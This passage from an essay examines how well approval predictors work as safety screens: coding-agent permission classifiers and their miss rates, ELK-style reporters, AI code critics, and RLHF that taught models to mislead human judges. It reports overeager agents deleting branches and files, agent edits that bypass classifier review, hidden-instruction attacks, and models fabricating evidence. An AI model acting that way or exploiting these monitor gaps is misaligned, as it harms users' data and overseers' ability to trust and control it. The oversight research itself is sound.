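Malik and colleagues checked whether reward models that scored well on their benchmark were useful. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so the benchmark is a good guide for choosing a reward model to rank answers.

The score was a much worse guide for choosing a reward model to train on. When Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, those that scored between about 50% and 68% gave similarly good results. Some higher-scoring reward models gave worse results, mainly because they started from a different model than the one being trained. This happened even when the two models were Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3, which are both versions of the same base model.

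Lai and colleagues compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. A model trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's verdicts collapsed even as its reward rose. RRM-32B had more often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's use of bullet points. Across the judges used for training, accuracy correlated with the training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while a score that also required sound reasons correlated at above 0.9. These correlations need replication, because they rest on a few related judges, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference reasons and decided which reasons matched them.

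*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives another reason why accuracy predicts so little. Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but an error about an answer the model almost never produces during training has little effect. An undeservedly low score for a mediocre answer can even help, by keeping the model from getting stuck on it. The researchers designed a measure that accounts for some of this and tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the improvement from training better than accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

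These studies test predictors used to rank responses or provide rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about predictors used as screens. For instance, a company can't calculate a screen's miss rate from its RewardBench 2 score.

### Outputs made to pass

Good agreement on one set of cases may not carry over to slightly altered ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. But in a test on medical concepts, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when the concepts were perturbed.

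Optimizing a process for the predictor's approval creates a harder problem. The 10% miss rate in the example is an average over the bad outputs that the process happened to produce. If the process learns to produce outputs like the 10 that passed, the miss rate on its new bad outputs could approach 100% even if the predictor stays the same. Reviewing the original 10,000 outputs more carefully would not show how likely this is, because the process was not being optimized for the predictor's approval when it produced them.

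## Automatic approval of coding agents' actions

Coding agents are the setting where screens have come closest to replacing everyday human approval. When the agent tries to run a command, a second model determines whether to allow it, usually without notifying the user. Anthropic introduced such a system, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default in Claude Code in August. OpenAI released a counterpart, Auto-review, in April. Both companies have published error rates.

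### What reaches auto mode's classifier

Anthropic developed auto mode in response to mishaps in which Claude was trying to help, and it lists several from inside the company. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, from a shared server. In another, it tried to restructure a database in live use. Anthropic calls such actions overeager because they serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user would approve.

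Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude can read and search files without a check, since that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because developers can inspect and undo those edits. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode keeps users' standing permissions if they are narrow, such as permission to run the project's tests. It suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the agent do almost anything without a check.

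The classifier is a general language model with a long prompt. At launch, the prompt had more than twenty rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using untrusted code and bypassing review. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reproduced some of them. For example, the agent may install software packages the project already lists, but not packages it has chosen itself. The launch rules also blocked the agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, but by November Anthropic allowed this by default. Because the standards are written in plain prose, the company can change them without collecting new labels from reviewers.

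The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Leaving out the explanations stops the agent from steering the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. Leaving out the output keeps hostile text in files and web pages away from the classifier. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When it received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had clearly asked for.

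The drawback is that the classifier often can't check facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information. For example, before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

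### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower stage gets the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these results in March:

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
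|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch actions that the fast stage wrongly let through. It clears about 95% of the safe actions that reach it and about 11% of the overeager ones.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are overeager. The fast stage would flag about 9 of them along with 849 safe actions, which would interrupt a long task far too often. After the reasoning stage, about 8 overeager and 40 safe actions would remain blocked, so five in six blocks would still be false alarms. Anthropic has in effect accepted one more missed overeager action in exchange for about 800 fewer false alarms.

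The 17% is a rough figure. It amounts to about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

### What happens after a block

After a block, the session continues, and Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode hands over to the user. False alarms therefore disrupt little, because most of them lead to only one retry, but every retry is also another chance for an unsafe action to pass the screen.

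In March, auto mode ended a session with no user present once it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but Claude now keeps working. This is convenient for overnight jobs, but it removes the escalation to a person in the setting most like an automated development process.

### Working out what the user agreed to

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the risky step but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the version history on the server. The request is evidence of consent to something, but it doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier and the classifier treated that as permission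 for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The current rules are meant to define in advance what a user's consent covers. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, some blocks are absolute, such as the one on leaking private data. Others can be lifted by a written exception or by a message in which the user describes the exact action. "Force-push this branch" therefore permits a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not, nor does "you can force-push", because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval normally covers one action.

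The classifier should read approvals narrowly and refusals broadly, which is a sensible way to handle the ambiguity of a bare yes or no. If the user says "don't push", for example, it should block every push until the user withdraws the instruction. However, the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and a long session gets condensed to save space, so the message containing the prohibition can disappear. Anthropic advises users who need certainty to write a fixed rule instead.

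How often the agent oversteps also depends on how clearly the user states what it may do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. The rate of overeager behaviour was 17.1% without the statement and 0% with it. (The 17.1% is unrelated to the classifier's 17% miss rate.) People rarely write such statements in ordinary work, so overeager actions are likely to be most common when a screen has the least evidence of what the user wanted.

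### Why another test found 81% misses

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a test in which auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many things they could affect and how much was at stake. A fixed rule based on owner, ticket number and environment determined what the agent was allowed to change for each request. The agent made 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe.

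| | Unsafe changes | Missed | Safe changes | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits, not reviewed | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Part of the 81% comes from changes that the classifier never received. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed what was in storage. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder on the assumption that they are ordinary coding. The agent was using the tool that was available, not trying to evade the check.

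The 70.3% has a different explanation. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as a user's old job next to a colleague's job with nearly the same name. Choosing correctly required information about who owned what, which was in the command output that the classifier's input leaves out. The classifier seems to have reacted to general signs of risk instead. When the target was a live system rather than a test system, false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

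Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues' requests were written to test the limits of what the user had authorized. A miss rate depends on both the screen and the mix of cases. If half of a company's overeager actions resembled Anthropic's cases and half resembled Ji and colleagues', the overall miss rate would be about 49%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's 17%. They ran each request once, with one model, on the April version of auto mode, and another language model judged most of the outcomes. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

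The test is still useful evidence about vague maintenance requests. The agent safely completed 29.7% of the tasks without any permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode, a small gain.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain folders and run commands but cannot, for example, reach the internet. It needs permission to do anything outside those limits. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that the reviewer should be separate because an agent trained to finish a task has a reason to treat a permission check as an obstacle.

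In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. This 240-fold reduction is in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports overall.

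The sandbox handles about 93% of the actions before the reviewer is involved. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions it reviewed, or about 99%. This rate mainly measures convenience, because the snapshot doesn't show whether the seven denials were right or how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. Its 9.7% miss rate is lower than auto mode's 17%, but the two systems were tested on different cases, and auto mode's were real. On synthetic cases of data leaks, auto mode missed only 5.7%.

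The companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer should see. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, says the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates and command output, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up. This access should help it answer questions such as who owns a job, but it gives the agent's own account of events more influence. In a test that Anthropic commissioned on hostile instructions hidden in web content and other material, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none against Claude Code with auto mode. The difference is weak evidence about the two reviewers, because the latest Claude models allowed only 0.09% of attempts even without a reviewer.

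After a denial, Codex gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. Three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, end its turn. A user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

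Neither system protects users who switch it off. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explaining why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files. The model had tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. This happened most often when Codex was running with full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review.

### Running a command before approving it

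Both reviewers mostly judge a command by its text and the surrounding conversation, but the text doesn't always show what the command does. For example, developers often use `make clean` to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project and could include the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs a coding agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the command there with the network disconnected. It records what happens and condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords read. A language model compares this report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

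This addresses the gap that Drexler left between approval and consequences, because Caper replaces the forecast of a command's effects with an observation:

P(approve) ≈ P(approve | observed effects)

Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command damages a file that the user never mentioned. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but no damage, so blocking the main command in that version was a false alarm. They then gave the same approver different information.

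| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Using predicted effects let the approver prevent slightly more harm than using observed ones, but it also caused a huge number of false alarms. The predicting model could not read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that used a compiled program. When the approver saw observed effects, it could tell the dangerous command from its safe twin. In one task, a command for updating a database also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

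With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model as the agent, so this was not the version that Anthropic ships. When they replaced the classifier in Claude Code with Caper and kept both models the same, harm fell to 6.9%, so the information fairly clearly mattered more than the model.

The advantage was smaller on a more varied set of 682 tasks from an existing benchmark. Harm occurred in 19.7% of them without any approval step, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The agent safely finished 48.6% of the tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% without any approval step, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

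Observation also has limits. Caper can undo changes to files in its workspace, but it cannot recall an email or reverse a payment, so it has to keep the command from reaching the outside world. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs. Many effects that matter in AI development appear only much later, such as when a model trained on private chats repeats someone's address.

### Compared with asking people

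Whether these screens improve on human approval depends on how carefully people would have reviewed the actions. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

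An independent experiment by Yan did not find the large advantage for automatic review that Anthropic found. The group in which a model reviewed the assistant's actions and referred some to the user blocked about 54% of the excessive ones, compared with about 60% for people who decided every case. This difference could be due to chance. One likely reason automatic review showed no advantage is that participants faced only 18 actions, described in plain language, so they had little time to get tired.

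Similarly, when Anthropic launched auto mode, it called the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action.

### How far this bears out Drexler

Auto mode and Auto-review support the most practical part of Drexler's proposal. A few pages of rules and a handful of messages from the user can govern thousands of actions, and the agent often replaces a blocked action with a better one.

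They are general language models that apply written criteria, though, rather than approval predictors trained on a record of human reactions. The models' background knowledge of what people object to probably helps, and much of it comes from the kinds of text Drexler listed, but the published tests don't separate its effect from that of the rules. The model in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* is closer to what Drexler described, because it learns from users' past choices about sharing data. It predicted 66.9% of choices correctly for people with no history, and one to four earlier decisions improved this by 10.8%.

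A general model of human approval can predict that people dislike having their work deleted, but that doesn't establish whether a particular user has just asked for the deletion, or whose work it is. The screens also have to determine these facts, a problem Drexler hardly discussed. Auto mode's worst known errors come from getting them wrong, so a better model of what people generally approve of might do little to reduce those errors.

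Both companies warn against relying fully on their systems. Anthropic tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not be relied on to stop a model that is strategically hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do the damage inside the sandbox. Willison objects to the whole approach because a model may give different answers to the same question. He would rather depend on a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network access.

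Drexler wanted to screen designs and finished systems, whereas these reviewers judge one action at a time. The earlier proposal to train a customer-service model on unfiltered support chats, for example, is a few edited lines in a file inside the project folder. Auto mode would normally allow that edit without consulting the classifier, and Codex could make it without leaving its sandbox. People could stop it only later, by reviewing the code or testing the resulting model.

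## Predicting approval of work that people cannot evaluate

Suppose an edit would add unfiltered support chats to a model's training set. A reviewer can read the edit in a few minutes, but testing the model trained on those chats takes much longer, and no test can cover everything customers might type. The reviewer's approval is therefore weaker evidence about the trained model than about the edit, and the same is true of a prediction of that approval.

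### Three classes of artifact

People can judge some technical work unaided. For example, a developer can usually tell whether a short bug fix or a new error message is good by reading it. Approval mostly matches quality in such cases, so a model that has learned to predict approval has also mostly learned to predict quality.

Other work takes time or tools to judge, such as a setup script that downloads a second program, or a scientific paper that comes with data and code. The verdict depends on how the reviewer examines the work, so developers have to decide which review procedure the predictor should imitate. The natural choice is to predict considered approval, meaning the verdict a reviewer would give after examining the work carefully.

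Nobody can directly judge a third class of work. A codebase of several million lines is too large for anyone to keep in mind, a trained network consists of billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and a machine-made proof may be too long and intricate to follow. People approve such things anyway, based on test scores, demonstrations, summaries or the developer's reputation. A model of their approval therefore predicts how they will react to that evidence, and its predictions are informative about the work only to the extent that the evidence is.

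Mathematicians also accept proofs they have not fully checked. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the same blog, he says he gave up on fully understanding several famous human proofs and trusted the authors and other readers. It is reasonable to decide this way. A predictor trained on such decisions would learn to rely on signs like a computer check or the interest of respected experts, and it would do well as long as those signs accompany correct proofs.

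Work can also move from one class to another. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs of the refutation, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. But simplification isn't guaranteed. *Even more on AI and math* describes a researcher who struggled with an AI proof that settled one of their own open problems. The proof was well written on the surface, but it gave little intuition and continued through complications that would have made most mathematicians look for a simpler route.

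### The human simulator and the direct reporter

The best-known account of the central difficulty is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating complicated machinery in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted videos. A model learns to predict their judgments, and the system then searches for actions whose predicted videos people would like.

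Some of those videos show a diamond because it is safe, and others because somebody has swapped it for a fake or hacked the camera. To predict the hacked camera's picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the hacking internally. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and the problem is how to get the system to report it.

The obvious method is to train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers that people supply in cases simple enough for them to be sure. But two very different reporters would fit those answers. A direct reporter (Christiano and colleagues call it a direct translator) answers from the system's own information, while a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

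The same split could occur with the customer-service model. A company might train a reporter to indicate whether a model gives away customers' addresses, using small models for the training because reviewers can test them thoroughly.

| | Gives away addresses? | Do reviewers' tests reveal it? | Human simulator | Direct reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model A | Yes | Yes | "Leaks" | "Leaks" |
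| Small model B | No | No leak to reveal | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Large model C | Yes, if a user quotes an old order number | No | "Safe" | "Leaks" |

If all the training cases resemble A and B, both reporters fit them perfectly. The two reporters differ only on C, the case the company built the reporter for.

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse because training favours a reporter that repeats them. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 models and get 10 wrong because their tests missed a leak. Both reporters answer with 99% confidence, but the human simulator copies the 10 mistakes and the direct reporter does not. The simulator's total loss is 1,000 × −ln(0.99), or about 10. The direct reporter's is higher, at 990 × −ln(0.99) + 10 × −ln(0.01), or about 56.

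A human simulator fails if the company wanted to know about leaks, but it succeeds as an approval predictor, which is supposed to predict what people would say. When it passes model C, its prediction is correct because the reviewers would approve.

Drexler's separation of approval from consequences suggests a way to describe what is missing. Both calculations below use the same estimates of how people feel about each outcome:

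human simulator: P_R(leak) · P(approve | leak) + P_R(no leak) · P(approve | no leak)

direct reporter: P_M(leak) · P(approve | leak) + P_M(no leak) · P(approve | no leak)

P_R is the reviewers' estimate and P_M is the machine's own. As before, suppose people approve 95% of the time if nothing leaks and 2% if something does. Reviewers who have seen clean test results might put the risk of a leak at 1%, which gives 94% approval. If the risk is 90% based on the machine's own information, approval is 11%. Screening requires this second approval figure, which records of human approval don't supply.

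Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply the same argument to language models in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. A language model's "camera" is the process that collects its training text, so the model predicts what people would write, given what they could see. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such predictors could still be very useful if people carefully choose what to condition them on. But they agree that planning directly with one would probably require access to its latent knowledge. Screening what an automated process may build is fairly close to planning. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) have since defined the problem formally with causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's decisions and surrounding variables affect one another.

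All of this assumes that the machine has information the reviewers lack. Many of today's screens may be unable to detect that model C leaks, because they receive only the code or the test report. In that case, a direct reporter would give an honest but incorrect answer.

### Code that passes its tests

Merge decisions are among the most common human judgements of technical work, and tests are the most common automatic check. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

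The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests.

The original fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so people could judge them with little help, yet only 68% passed a second review. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the average fix as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

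Some of the rejected AI changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, even though the tests had passed. The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. When the maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't take the gap as a limit on what AI can do.

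A predictor trained on merge decisions should therefore pick up much that tests miss, because maintainers can see bad style and misplaced edits. It will learn less about faults that appear only when the program runs. The maintainers in this study were also poorly placed to find those faults, because they had no tests to run and knew only that the changes had passed some.

### AI critics and research papers

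An AI critic looks for flaws and explains them to a person, who then judges the work. In 2024, OpenAI trained one called CriticGPT to criticize code written by other models. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarizes the results. The critic caught more bugs than unaided people, and people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. It also found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. It sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone.

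AI review has become routine since these results. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presented OpenAI's later reviewer. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) reported that it reviewed every internal pull request and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. It did much better with access to the whole codebase than with the changed lines alone. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers inside OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

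Positive reactions and changed code show that developers found the comments convincing, not necessarily that the comments were right. They also give no information about bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI chose to accept more missed bugs to reduce false alarms and keep developers' trust.

A model trained to predict scientific peer reviewers' verdicts would not learn to penalize errors that reviewers don't check for. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that AI reviewers had opened a paper's code and found problems there. One commented that a human reviewer would not have looked at the raw code, and that if the code was as it appeared, the paper's core data were basically wrong.

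The scientists had the same difficulty when they judged the AI reviews. One wrote that the AI reviewer "seems to be correct here", but could not be certain without going through all the code. That verdict would be recorded in a dataset as approval of the review, although the scientist had not confirmed that the review was right.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effects of training a model on a substitute for human approval. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing programs. People then judged 250 answers from each model, before and after training, with three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program. The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python.

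In a pilot study, people usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. For the programming task, the researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness predicted people's verdicts less well, with a correlation of only 0.49.

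After training, people approved wrong answers much more often:

| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of careful, untimed verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly improved. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The programs had become harder to read and no longer contained the mistakes that people usually look for. On the reading task, the model had learned to fabricate more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for the wrong answer.

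When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the problem came mainly from the reward, not from training itself. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the models of 2026.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding language models only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned strategies, including fabrication. The reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, whether or not it was honest. But the researchers also found that combining guidance about strategy, a better starting model and a reward that penalized misaligned tactics could make models both more honest and more persuasive, so the problem is at least partly one of design.

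### Getting AI to help the reviewer

A natural response is to predict what people would approve if they had AI assistance. Results from AI critics give this some support. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a test on 1,000 verified pull requests in which combining several AI reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67%. F1 combines the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

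But a helper can also mislead people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss hard questions about physics, probability and logic with an AI adviser. An earlier group had answered only 47% of the questions correctly when choosing between two options, so people could not judge the answers for themselves. Each adviser argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one.

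People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, people followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. In another experiment, with feedback, people relied on AI advisers more than on human ones (83% against 65%). The participants in the first experiment were psychology students with little at stake. Professional reviewers would probably be more sceptical, but they too would get little feedback on work that nobody can evaluate.

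AI assistance should be safest when it produces something the person can check. If a critic tells the reviewer to type a certain order number and read the address that comes back, the reviewer can confirm the leak in seconds. A helper that finds no problem can't give the reviewer similar evidence to check. AI assistance may therefore do more to justify rejections than approvals, even though a problem that a screen misses leads to a wrongful approval.

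Christiano and colleagues see a further limit even if every helper is honest, because training a network can be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that people can follow. In their example, a model that can explain why a protein folds the way it does might take far more resources to train than one that only predicts how it folds. Developers who insisted on the explanation could then fall behind those who didn't.

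### Training on easy cases

People could also label only the cases they are sure of and hope that the predictor generalizes to harder ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the machine already has the information and reporting it may be the simplest way to answer. But the human simulator, which answers as a person would, fits the easy cases equally well, so success depends on whether training happens to produce a predictor that reports the machine's information instead.

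Training a reporter on deliberately planted flaws can make it less likely to imitate a reviewer who would miss them. In the vault example, a person could secretly hack the camera and then label the case truthfully. At the company, engineers could train models to leak addresses in ways that their colleagues' tests miss, and label those models "leaks". A reporter that imitates an ordinary reviewer would get these cases wrong, and training would correct it.

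A more sophisticated simulator would survive, though, by imitating a reviewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would fail only on flaws that depend on something people don't know. Christiano and colleagues therefore reject the method, since they want one that works even in the worst case, but it might work very well for a company that screens ordinary code changes.

Another idea, described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward a reporter for sensitivity to the real state of the world. For example, the diamond might be safe in one case and stolen in another, while the camera shows the same picture in both. A direct reporter can tell the cases apart, but a human simulator has to give the same answer to both. However, a reporter might also earn the reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference between the cases.

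There is some evidence that success at detecting planted flaws does not predict success at detecting natural ones. Earlier researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it scored 99.3% at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to adapt the detector to their own model, which had become misleading without anyone intending it, and found it hardly better than guessing. This result comes from one method and one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that a detector of sabotage will also detect ordinary persuasive errors.

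### Approving the statement and letting a machine check the rest

In some fields, people can avoid judging most of the work. For example, Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. If the check succeeds, a person only has to judge whether the theorem's formal statement has the intended meaning.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an impressive example. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true. It says that there is some c above 0 for which every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). As Fortnow explains, OpenAI's algorithm takes time of roughly

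2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

apart from constants and smaller factors. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. The accompanying Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

A human reader can check whether the formal statement is the right one in far less time than it takes to follow the proof. The day after the announcement, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* having checked the statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for the weaker bound. Commenters on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), another post on Fortnow's blog, identified this as the step to scrutinize. One thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean, and another warned that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalized.

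Companies can also delegate this step to AI. Anthropic posted its own refutation with a Lean proof that its paper describes as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) adds that, according to the paper, Anthropic also left it to AI models to compare the printed version with the Lean proof. The computer's check of each step of the proof is just as good either way, but it can't establish that the formal text and the text people read make the same claim.

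A correct statement can also fall short of what a client wants. Szeider calculated that the algorithm that achieves OpenAI's bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem still holds because it describes what happens as n grows without limit. But if a company had asked for a faster 3-SAT program and approved this one because of its proof, it would have received a program that does an exhaustive search on every input the company could give it.

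Translating claims into Lean used to be the main obstacle. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a step that was very complicated to formalize, though it was so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier account of the proof. AI is quickly removing this obstacle. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in a single day, some with Lean proofs.

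Few properties of an AI system can be stated as exactly as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. "The model never outputs an address from this list" is exact, and a simple filter can enforce it. But a model could satisfy it and still tell a stranger that a customer lives in the blue house opposite the station. "The model respects customers' privacy" covers that case, but nobody can write it in Lean. METR's results show the same gap on a small scale, because the tests specified only part of what maintainers wanted. According to Vaughan (2026), *The Verification Horizon*, by a team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that checking whether code matches what its user meant has become harder than writing it.

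### Approving the process

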